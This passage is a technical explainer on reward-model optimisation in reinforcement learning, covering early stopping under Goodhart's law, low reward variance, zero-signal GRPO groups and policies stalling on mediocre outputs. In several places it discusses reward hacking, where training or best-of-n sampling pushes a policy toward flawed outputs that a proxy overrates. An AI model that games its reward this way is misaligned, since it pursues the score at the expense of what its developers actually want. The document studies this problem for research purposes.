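To see why, let α now stand for the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy's slope. The left-hand side is cos α times the steepness. A true reward tilted by θ to the opposite side makes an angle of α + θ with the direction of travel, and it falls if that angle exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos α < sin θ. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

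In the robot example, the proxy gains 3.16 per unit of distance before the bend and 1 after it. With θ = 45° the threshold is 2.24, so the rule stops at the bend. Stopping there avoids a loss of 0.33 if the true reward is 2x − y, but misses a further gain of 0.67 if it is x + 2y.

The rule guarantees that no step before the stop lowers true reward, provided that θ is at least as large as the real angle, though it stops sooner than necessary if θ is larger. If θ is too small, the loss can be as large as it would be without the rule.

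The paper also claims that the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point on a steepest-ascent path. This is true of the robot with two doors but not in general. With three doors, a proxy of 4x + 3y + 2z and θ = 25°, the rule stops at the second bend, where the smallest possible gain in true reward since the start is 3.52. Continuing to the end would raise this minimum to 3.56. The true reward that loses most on the last leg had gained enough by the second bend that its total gain is still at least 3.56 at the end.

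Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee has a similar form, and its factor √(1 − r²) equals sin θ if the correlation r is cos θ. The two guarantees differ mainly in how they measure distance. Laidlaw and colleagues use χ² divergence, which gives a much larger distance for a move towards something the base policy rarely does, while Karwowski and colleagues treat all states and actions alike.

### What stopping early costs

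The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it usually gave up true reward that further optimisation would have gained. The table shows this loss with the entropy bonus, and the other method gave similar figures. "Path" environments are gridworlds with a hidden route on which the agent receives no penalty.

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |
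| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Gridworld | 29% | 21% |
| Path | 41% | 36% |
| Cliff | 44% | 44% |

The stopping rule sometimes gained true reward, by as much as 62% in one path environment. Among experiments where full optimisation caused a fall in true reward, based on a line fitted to the results, the rule breaks even when the fall is about 21% of the full range. Most falls were much smaller, so even in these experiments the rule typically lost more reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it only where avoiding a fall matters more than performance.

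They suggest that when the stopping rule triggers, the optimiser should pause while people give more information to narrow down the true reward, then resume climbing with a better proxy and a smaller θ. In the robot example, it would be enough to ask at the bend whether left turns at door 2 are good or bad. They proved that this procedure ends at the best policy if the answers eventually identify the true reward, but they didn't test it.

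The other difficulty is finding θ. The researchers could calculate it in their experiments because they had written both rewards. One reader of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the Alignment Forum post that introduced the paper, objected that a bound on the angle assumes away the central problem, which is proxies that fail completely outside familiar conditions. The geometry can represent such a proxy, since a large error in unfamiliar states produces a large angle. But someone who checked only familiar states would underestimate the angle and lose the guarantee. For example, a tester who watched the robot only at door 1 would find that both rewards favour left turns and might put the angle at zero.

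### When five degrees is too much

Even a small error in the angle can be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a problem with three states: a waiting state, a stepping stone and a goal. The goal leads back to the waiting state, and an agent that tries to leave the waiting state rarely succeeds. Suppose it succeeds 1% of the time, and the rewards are 0 for waiting, −1 for the stepping stone and 20 for the goal. An agent that always tries to move on completes a round in 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest possible average.

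Now suppose the proxy gives the stepping stone +1 instead of −1. The two slopes are only about 5° apart, but the best policy under the proxy is to stay on the stepping stone for ever, because staying earns a proxy reward of 1 per step and moving on earns 0.21. Staying earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

The reversal happens because the agent can reach the goal at most once in 102 steps, which makes the set of achievable frequencies a very flat triangle. Both slopes point almost straight out from the triangle's long upper edge, so a slight tilt can put them on opposite sides of that outward direction. The early-stopping rule would halt the path at that edge with θ = 5°, but would let the optimiser continue to the worst policy with θ = 2°.

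Marklund and colleagues expect this kind of error to be common. People often choose something for what it leads to, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them for their health. Standard reward learning treats such a choice as evidence that the thing is good in itself, so it assigns too much reward to things people choose as a means to an end.

### What does not carry over to neural networks

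In the space of frequencies, a climber cannot get stuck on a lower peak, because the straight line from any policy to the best one stays inside the solid and reward rises steadily along it. But getting stuck can protect true reward. In the row of eleven positions, a local maximum of the proxy stopped one climber where true reward was highest. A linear proxy has no such peaks, so the climb continues to the proxy's best policy.

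Training adjusts parameters instead of frequencies, and the parameters can create inferior peaks. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that none arise in finite problems if the policy can be any mixture of actions in each state and training starts from a wide enough range of states. They also gave an example where one does arise. An agent pays 1 per step to stay on the left, nothing to stay on the right and 2 to switch sides. A single parameter p sets the probability of choosing right, whichever side the agent is on. The long-run cost per step is

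(1 − p)(1 + 3p),

which is 1 at p = 0, rises to 1.33 at p = 1/3 and falls to 0 at p = 1. A gradient method that starts below 1/3 moves to p = 0 and stays there, although the best policy is available at p = 1. With a separate probability for each side, the agent could learn to stay on the right before it learned to leave the left. Neural networks also share parameters between states, though among far more of them.

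Parameters can also create flat regions. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that when a policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state, gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy under suitable conditions. However, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that, for such policies, the time this takes can grow faster than exponentially with how far ahead the agent must plan.

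Another reader of the blog post argued that the results can't show why language models overshoot, because training them probably differs too much from steepest ascent in this space. The linear picture does apply to language models, but the path through the space depends on the network's parameters, and the experiments did not include a neural network.

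## Flat rewards: why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Policy-gradient training can be slow even when the reward model ranks every output correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the speed of training depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are for the outputs the policy is likely to produce. A reward model that ranks these outputs correctly but gives them nearly equal scores can take far longer to improve a policy than one that makes some ranking mistakes but separates the scores clearly.

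### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it puts in the same order as the true reward does. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Reward variance measures those gaps:

Var = the average, over outputs y drawn from the policy, of (r(y) − r̄)²,

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. It also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn outputs.

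Suppose a policy has three possible outputs, and two reward models score them:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Accurate model | Coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 49% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| C | 1% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The accurate model orders all three pairs correctly but gives A and B almost the same score. The coarse model wrongly ranks B above C, so its accuracy is two thirds. Its reward variance is 0.25, about 2,200 times the accurate model's 0.0001.

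### Why the gradient vanishes

Language models use the softmax function to turn internal scores into probabilities. In the simplest softmax policy, each output i has its own parameter θᵢ and a probability πᵢ proportional to e^θᵢ. The slope of the average reward with respect to θᵢ is then

πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄).

This product is small if the output is rare or if its reward is close to the average. Under the accurate model, A and B have rewards close to the average and C is rare, so the slopes are −0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. Under the coarse model, the slopes are −0.25, 0.25 and 0.004.

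If training follows the exact gradient, the coarse model raises average true reward from 0.4 to 0.6 in about 2.5 units of training time (step size multiplied by the number of steps). The accurate model takes about 250. The coarse model's advantage is temporary, because it eventually leads the policy to B, with a true reward of 0.8, while the accurate model leads to C, with a true reward of 1.

A similar result holds for neural networks. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved that the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's reward variance. The constant depends on the length of the output and on how sensitive the network's internal scores are to changes in its parameters.

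The gradient can grow only as the policy changes, and a small gradient changes the policy slowly. In the example, reward variance would rise if C became common, because C's score stands out, but C's probability initially grows by only 0.14% per unit of time. Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

They conclude that the time t needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

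t ≥ c / (average reward variance)^(1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts under the starting policy. The bound applies to gains in both proxy reward and true reward, with or without a KL penalty. It assumes a policy that chooses each token through a softmax, rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients, and infinitely small steps. The factor c depends on the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. That sensitivity could in theory grow during training and offset the low variance, but the experiments suggest that it doesn't in practice.

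The formula gives only a minimum time. A thousandfold drop in variance raises that minimum tenfold, but the actual time can grow much more. In the three-output example, the minimum times for the two reward models differ 13-fold, while the actual times differ about 100-fold. High variance doesn't guarantee fast progress either, partly because mediocre outputs can gain probability and hold up training for a long time, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proved.

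For policies with a separate parameter for each output, Razin and colleagues also proved that a reward model's accuracy alone does not determine how fast the policy learns. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes learning arbitrarily slow, while another that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly makes it fast. The second model scores one good output much higher than all the others and misorders the rest. Learning then takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is that output's starting probability, so this bound guarantees fast learning only if the policy already produces the output reasonably often.

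### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward and trained five proxies on comparisons it had labelled. The proxies differed in how many of their training prompts had answers from the policy rather than from an existing dataset.

They also built a reward model that was perfectly accurate but flat. For half of the prompts, they multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001, which kept the ranking but removed almost all the differences between scores. They then put every reward model on a common scale, because multiplying all rewards by a factor k multiplies their variance by k².

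| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

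Training used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. With two answers per prompt, as here, the size of each update depends on the difference between their rewards. Reward variance measures how large that difference tends to be.

The accurate but flat model raised true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, one of the proxies even raised true reward faster than training on ArmoRM itself did. The table shows how strongly two properties of a reward model, and a combination of them, correlated with the gains after one epoch, which covered half of the prompts:

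| Property | Correlation with proxy-reward gain | Correlation with true-reward gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 |

The combined measure predicted true reward best, since a fast rise in proxy reward helps only if the proxy is reasonably accurate.

The negative correlations come from only six reward models and do not mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the five ordinary proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together. Only the artificially flat model combined high accuracy with low variance, and it was slow because half of its prompts provided almost no signal. The early lead of a proxy over ArmoRM is better evidence that an accurate reward model can teach slowly, because nobody had flattened ArmoRM's scores.

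The correlation between variance and true-reward gain was also weaker in other settings. It was 0.409 with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and fell to 0.259 when the starting policy had learned from the same dataset as the reward models. The five proxies then had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so variance could explain little of the difference between them.

With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies than under ArmoRM, and in some cases it could fall. A run can therefore gain true reward quickly because its proxy has high variance, then overshoot because the same proxy is inaccurate, as in the curves Gao and colleagues measured. Policies trained with the more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence, so they improved more slowly per training step but changed less for the same gain.

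Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the reward model that led to the highest true reward differed between policies. One of these, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every starting policy and raised proxy reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise true reward the most.

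### Why best-of-n needs only the ranking

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the outputs, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, no matter how small the gaps between its scores are.

In the three-output example, best-of-100 with the accurate model returns C whenever it appears among the 100 draws, which happens 63% of the time, and otherwise almost always returns B. The average true reward is 0.93. With the coarse model it is 0.80, because best-of-100 almost always returns B. The accurate model is thus better for selection, even though gradient training with it was 100 times slower. A developer who chose reward models by testing them with best-of-n would miss this slow training.

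### Larger steps and larger rewards

Scaling up the rewards may not fix the slow training caused by low reward variance, even though multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. With exact gradients and a single prompt, this scaling would speed up training as much as making each step ten times larger. But real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs. When the true gradient is close to zero, the estimate may be mostly noise, which larger rewards amplify along with the signal. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards did not change the pattern of results. They used the optimiser Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of a uniform change in scale.

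A larger learning rate has a similar weakness, because prompts with low variance still contribute little compared with the rest of the batch. The 2023 paper tested this remedy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages of text, along with two other common ones: a higher sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, and a bonus for entropy. The starting model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its outputs had the same low reward.

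| Training method | Average reward on training questions |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.10 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.01–0.05 |
| Higher temperature | 0.04–0.08 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01–0.08 |
| Supervised training first | 0.54 |

Raising temperature and entropy did not help, because more random text is rarely a better answer. Supervised training on correct answers worked because its gradient doesn't vanish in the same way. In the simplest softmax policy, supervised training raises the correct output's parameter with a gradient of 1 − π, where π is that output's probability. Policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for the correct output and 0 for the rest, has a gradient of π(1 − π). If π is 1%, the supervised gradient is 0.99 and the policy gradient is 0.0099.

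The supervised stage could be short. When it used 40% of the usual steps and examples for only 1% of the inputs, later policy-gradient training reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised stage. Someone still has to supply good answers, which is difficult for tasks that people can judge but not do. These experiments used small models and did not include reward models trained on human preferences.

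Policy gradient learned slowly even when poor sampling could not be the cause. The 2023 paper also tested classification tasks with so few possible outputs that the gradient could be computed exactly. On inputs with low reward variance, policy gradient still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

### Widening the gaps selectively

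*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changes the relative gaps between rewards instead of multiplying them all by the same factor. For each group of answers to a prompt, its method chooses new rewards with the highest possible variance while keeping the same average, staying within a fixed range and not reversing the order of any two answers. The new rewards take at most three distinct values.

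For example, four equally likely answers might have rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method changes these rewards to 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. The average stays at 0.45, while the variance rises from 0.03 to 0.21. The gap between the second and third answers grows from 0.1 to 0.8, and the gap between the third and fourth disappears. If the original gap of 0.1 was an error by the reward model, the method has made it eight times as large.

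In tests with two public reward models, this raised the true reward of a Pythia model faster than ordinary training, with almost no extra computation per step. Each run made only one pass through the prompts, so the tests don't show whether the wider gaps would cause more overshoot later. The benefit must come from changing the relative sizes of the gaps, because the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), already cancels any uniform rescaling within a group.

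### Pass-or-fail rewards and groups without a signal

In mathematics and programming, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, its reward variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% but only 0.0099 at p = 1%. The variance is equally low at p = 99%, but by then there is little room for improvement.

GRPO draws a group of G answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage, which determines how much training raises or lowers its probability:

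Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation).

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal. The probability of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G,

as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) sets out. With a 1% success rate and groups of eight, about 92% of groups contain no success. On average it takes 13 groups, or 104 answers, to get one with a success. Even with groups of 64, more than half would contain none.

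Low variance therefore slows training on hard problems, both because the exact gradient is small and because most groups provide no estimate of it.

Dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets the first problem. In large groups, it makes a prompt's average gradient proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p), according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). A problem with a 1% success rate then has a fifth of the influence of one with a 50% rate, instead of a twenty-fifth. However, training no longer maximises the average success rate, because the division also gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. Omitting it makes the advantages about a third as large in a group of eight with one success, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

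Dividing by the standard deviation does not make the advantage estimates more accurate. If one of eight answers is correct, the group average is 12.5%, but the policy's real success rate may be 1%, so the estimate understates how far above average the correct answer is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proved that the division rescales this kind of bias but does not remove it. With a learned reward model, the division can also amplify noise. Eight answers with scores between 0.500 and 0.501 receive advantages as large as eight with scores between 0 and 1, even if the score differences are only errors.

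### What it costs to find a signal

The most direct remedy is to discard the groups that have no signal. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling, which discards these groups and keeps drawing new ones until the batch is full of groups with both right and wrong answers. Adding it as the last of several changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. Training needed more answers per step but fewer steps, so the total time hardly changed.

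Dynamic sampling needed more computation in other projects. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to judge image quality, 15.75% of GRPO groups had no signal. Dynamic sampling removed them and slightly improved the results, but it needed 1.87 times as many answers and about 40% more time per epoch. The researchers went back to GRPO because the extra computation was impractical for larger models. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that dynamic sampling must generate complete answers before it can discard them. Another option is to select problems of suitable difficulty at the start of each training stage, but this also requires complete answers, to every problem in the training set, and the selection becomes outdated as the policy improves.

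In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about step 75. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. But *DAPO* describes a filter that drops whole groups of answers, so the cause is unclear.

Discarding groups also concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, an objection raised in *Reinforce-Ada* (2025). If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, dynamic sampling would discard 92% of its groups of eight answers. *Reinforce-Ada* instead draws more answers to the harder problems. This keeps them in the training data but requires a lot of sampling, since at a 1% success rate it takes 69 answers to have even a 50% chance of at least one success.

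*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of rare successes to make better use of them. This takes fewer than 30 lines of code but has no effect until a success occurs. *EmoGavel* (2026) adds the known correct answer to groups in which every answer was wrong, so it needs a reference answer, as supervised training does. Other methods calculate advantages from the randomness of the policy's word choices when all the rewards are equal. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews these methods and describes finding a principled signal for such groups without outside computation as still an open problem.

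### When no sampled answer is correct

More samples help little if the policy almost never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. The graph had ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model's success rate in training stayed at zero under all four algorithms they tried.

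Three of these algorithms should have helped. Two reward individual steps by estimating how much each one improves the chance of success, and the third encourages varied answers. But if every attempt fails both before and after a step, the improvement is zero, so the step rewards are flat too. Prakash and Buvanesh then estimated the value of each step with a stronger model that could solve the task 65% or 85% of the time. This produced a signal for at least half of the steps, but the policy's answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the stronger model was too different from the policy.

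Making half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five nodes, worked. The model learned these first and eventually solved the original task too, with no change to the algorithm. Easier problems with only two branches, or with two-node branches, did not help. With two branches, the model learned to try two and then answer, and with two-node branches it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. A developer who saw only the average might mistake this for steady partial progress on the whole set. The experiment used one model and one artificial task, so it doesn't show how to choose suitable easy problems in general.

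### Saddle points in large networks

Flat regions were already a concern in ordinary neural-network training. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points hinder the training of large networks more than poor local optima do. At a saddle point the slope is zero, as it is at a peak, but the surface rises in some directions and falls in others.

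At a local maximum, a function must fall in every direction. If it were equally likely to rise or fall in each of 100 directions, independently, the chance of it falling in all of them would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Real directions are not independent, but results from statistical physics also imply that poor local optima are extremely rare in typical random functions with many dimensions. Saddle points are common, and the plateaus around them can slow training so much that it appears to have reached a local optimum. Dauphin and colleagues found the predicted pattern in small image-classification networks.

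This supports Russell and Norvig's point that spaces with many dimensions usually have some way off a plateau. It also makes a halt in training weak evidence of a local optimum. But Dauphin and colleagues studied supervised training, and low reward variance flattens the landscape for a different reason, which is that likely outputs get similar rewards. This can happen in a policy with only three parameters, as in the example with A, B and C, and adding parameters does not make those rewards differ.

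The remedies differ too. Dauphin and colleagues' method escapes saddle points by taking larger steps in directions where the curvature is low. The theoretical counterpart for policy-gradient training is natural policy gradient, which corrects for the flatness that the softmax causes. However, it requires inverting a P × P matrix for a language model with P parameters, and with 2.8 billion parameters that matrix would have about 8 × 10¹⁸ entries.

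## Mediocre answers that trap training

Low reward variance slows policy-gradient training from the start. Training can also start fast, raise the average reward, and then stall because the policy almost always produces the same mediocre output. Shang, Strauss and colleagues at Princeton University analysed this trap in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They proved that a proxy that wrongly gives a mediocre output a low score can sometimes improve a policy faster than the true reward.

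### Probability times advantage

In the simplest softmax policy, an output's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) grows at the rate π(y) × (r(y) − r̄), the same slope that nearly vanishes under flat rewards. This rate is the output's probability times its advantage over the average reward, so the logit of a common mediocre output can grow faster than that of a rare excellent one.

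Suppose a policy starts with these outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Initial growth of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.0144 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.372 |
| Flawed | 0.01% | 1.1 | −1 | 0.00015 |
| Rest | 68.99% | −1 | −1 | −0.386 |

The average proxy reward is −0.44, so the advantages of the first three outputs are 1.44, 1.24 and 1.54. The mediocre output has the smallest advantage of the three, but its logit grows about 26 times as fast as the best output's and about 2,400 times as fast as the flawed one's.

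If training follows the exact gradient and the rest is treated as a single output, the mediocre output has 96% of the probability after 10 units of training time, and average true reward has risen from −0.44 to 0.73. After 1,000 units, the mediocre output has 99.9% and true reward has levelled off at 0.80. The best output's logit has risen throughout, but its probability has dropped to 0.05% because the mediocre output's logit rose much more. Because the best output has such a small probability and an advantage of only 0.2, its probability now grows so slowly that it doesn't reach 50% until about 14,000 units.

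The stall lasts far longer if many bad outputs share the remaining probability. Training then lowers each of their logits more slowly, so the average reward stays below 0.8 for longer and the mediocre output keeps gaining probability.

### Best-of-n on the same outputs

Best-of-n responds to the same scores very differently. It returns the flawed output if any of the n draws produces it, otherwise the best output if that appears, and otherwise the mediocre one. The average true reward is

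−1 + 2 × 0.9999ⁿ − 0.2 × 0.9899ⁿ − 1.8 × 0.6899ⁿ.

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.91 |
| 230 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | −0.26 |

This is a gain followed by a loss, one of the four curve shapes for best-of-n. The mediocre output cannot trap best-of-n, because one draw of the best output beats it. The flawed output takes a long time to trap gradient training, because it is so rare that its logit barely moves. But 10,000 draws include it 63% of the time, so heavy sampling overshoots while gradient training stalls.

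This contrast depends on the numbers in the table and on limited training time. If the best output were the common one, training would go straight to it. If the flawed output were common, training would overshoot too. Even with these numbers, the stall only postpones the overshoot, because with exact gradients and unlimited time this kind of policy always ends at the output with the highest proxy reward, which here is the flawed one.

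### The stall theorem

Shang and colleagues proved that such a stall can last arbitrarily long. Their theorem concerns a single prompt with one best output, one mediocre output and a set of equally bad ones. Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, and raising one output's logit has no direct effect on any other's. If p is the best output's starting probability, the time needed to get close to the highest true reward is

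- at least c₁ × p^(−14/13) when training on the true reward,
- at most c₂ / p when training on a proxy that gives the mediocre output the lowest score.

As p shrinks, the first time grows faster than the second, so the gap between them can exceed any given length.

The proof tracks the best output's probability, which falls at first because the mediocre output's logit grows much faster. It keeps falling at least until the mediocre output's probability is within about p^(14/13) of 1, ignoring constants. The gradient is at most proportional to the total probability of the other outputs, so the policy then needs time of order p^(−14/13) to move away from the mediocre output. Under the proxy, the mediocre output never has a positive advantage, and probability moves directly to the best output.

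The theorem shows that the trap exists but is little help in predicting when it will occur. The exponents differ by only 1/13, so a millionfold drop in p raises the guaranteed ratio between the two times less than threefold. The constants are also so loose that, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a target within 0.1 of the maximum, the bounds guarantee a gap only if p is below about 10⁻⁷⁸. The assumptions are restrictive too. For these rewards, the bad outputs must together start with 4% to 8% of the probability and the best output with less than about one in a million, so the mediocre output must start with at least 92%.

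The simulations start from more ordinary policies and use five outputs with the same three rewards: 1 for the best, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the other three. The mediocre output starts at 50% and the best at 5%, 10% or 15%. By the earlier formula, the mediocre output's logit initially grows eight times as fast as the best one's when the best starts at 5%, and 2.5 times as fast when it starts at 15%. In each case the policy concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated, for longer when the best output started out rarer. When the proxy gave the mediocre output −1 instead, the best output's probability rose from the start. Training on sampled outputs instead of exact gradients showed the same pattern.

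Researchers described the attraction to mediocre outputs in 2020, and *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls it the "softmax gravity well". This attraction is compatible with proofs that training eventually succeeds, because those proofs allow training to take a very long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives one upper bound of 5/(t c²) on the shortfall remaining after t steps, where c is the lowest probability that the best output has had so far. If c is 0.0004, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 only after about 310 million steps.

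### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy counts every pair that a reward model puts in the wrong order as an equally bad mistake. Shang and colleagues instead classify errors by their effect on policy-gradient training:

| Error in the proxy | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |
| A common bad output gets a mediocre score | Harmful, because training can stall on it |
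| An output's score is wrong but below the policy's starting average | Usually benign, because training makes the output rarer anyway |
| A very rare output gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time, because its logit hardly moves |
| A common mediocre output gets a low score | Can be beneficial, because training no longer stalls on it |

The third kind of error is harmful if the undervalued output is the best one. The guarantee for rare outputs weakens quickly with training time. In the simplest softmax policy, the output must start about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times rarer for each additional unit of time the proof covers.

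In the example with four kinds of output, the best output takes 14,000 units of training time to reach 50% if the proxy scores the mediocre output accurately, at 0.8. If the proxy wrongly scores it at −1, the best output reaches 50% after about 35 units. The error speeds up training even though it cuts the initial reward variance by more than nine tenths. Under the accurate score, variance starts high but collapses once nearly every output is the mediocre one.

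The same error makes best-of-n worse. The proxy now scores the mediocre output the same as the bad ones, so when the search finds nothing better, it picks among them at random. Average true reward drops from 0.77 to −0.32 at n = 10 and from 0.91 to 0.45 at n = 100. Conversely, overrating the flawed output is harmless in a short training run but ruins best-of-10,000. So whether an error is harmful depends on the optimiser as well as the proxy.

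### When outputs resemble one another

In a neural network, training on one output also changes the logits of others. Shang and colleagues model this by describing each output with a list of features, φ(y), and making its logit a weighted sum of them. The growth of y's logit is then

Σ π(z) × (r(z) − r̄) × ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum covers all outputs z, including y itself. The last factor is an inner product, which is positive for outputs with similar features and negative for outputs with opposed ones.

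If the best and mediocre outputs have opposed features, training the policy towards the mediocre output also moves it away from the best one. The stall then lasts longer, and from some starting points the policy never reaches the best output. If the two outputs have similar features, learning the mediocre one can help the policy learn the best one. Giving the mediocre output a low score can then do lasting harm, because training also suppresses the best output. For example, a low score for an almost correct program might make the policy less likely to use the method that the correct program needs.

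A different remedy is to keep the scores and change the update. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, multiply each output's contribution to the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1,

σ( advantage × surprisal / η ),

where σ is an S-shaped function, surprisal is −log π(y), and η sets how sharply the weight changes. Rare outputs with above-average rewards keep most of their influence, while rare outputs with below-average rewards lose nearly all of it. This weakens the trap because the bad outputs are what give the mediocre one a positive advantage.

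In one example, three outputs have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The second output's logit initially grows more than four times as fast as the first's. Ordinary policy gradient needed over 7,000 steps to escape the second output, and the weighted version escaped much faster.

Mei and Osband call their bound on the escape time logarithmic because it grows with the logarithm of how many times more common the mediocre output is than the best one. But the bound also has a factor of 1/ε, where ε is the total probability of all outputs except the mediocre one. If ε is 0.1%, this factor multiplies the bound by 1,000.

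They also constructed a case in which two situations share parameters and the weighted method gets stuck at an inferior policy. The method still recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient in tests with a small network on images of handwritten digits. None of this work involves an imperfect proxy. If the reward were an imperfect proxy, a method that leaves mediocre outputs sooner could also leave the truly best output sooner for a flawed output with a higher score.

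### Half credit for half the task

Developers face a similar choice when a task has several requirements. They can reward only answers that meet all of them, or they can give partial credit. Partial credit provides a signal even when no answer is fully correct, but it also gives some reward to mediocre answers.

Suppose a policy meets only the easier of two requirements in 50% of its answers, meets both in 1%, and meets neither in the rest. If each requirement earns half credit, the average reward is 0.26. If each group of answers shares one logit, the half-right group's logit rises about 16 times as fast as the fully correct group's. If only fully correct answers earn a reward, only that group has a positive advantage.

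Shang and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each. One pair of constraints required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained the model using GRPO with 96 answers per prompt.

When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with half credit but could learn both with all-or-nothing rewards. When it initially met both about equally often, both kinds of reward tended to work. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, showed similar patterns.

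Even in the setting where all-or-nothing rewards had the advantage, they taught both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the other half. The result depended on whether training happened to sample enough fully correct answers.

A large difference in starting difficulty did not always cause a stall either. With some other pairs, Qwen3-1.7B quickly learned both constraints under half credit, and for one of these pairs all-or-nothing rewards failed. The researchers chose the constraint pairs to illustrate different behaviours, so the experiments don't show how often each behaviour occurs.

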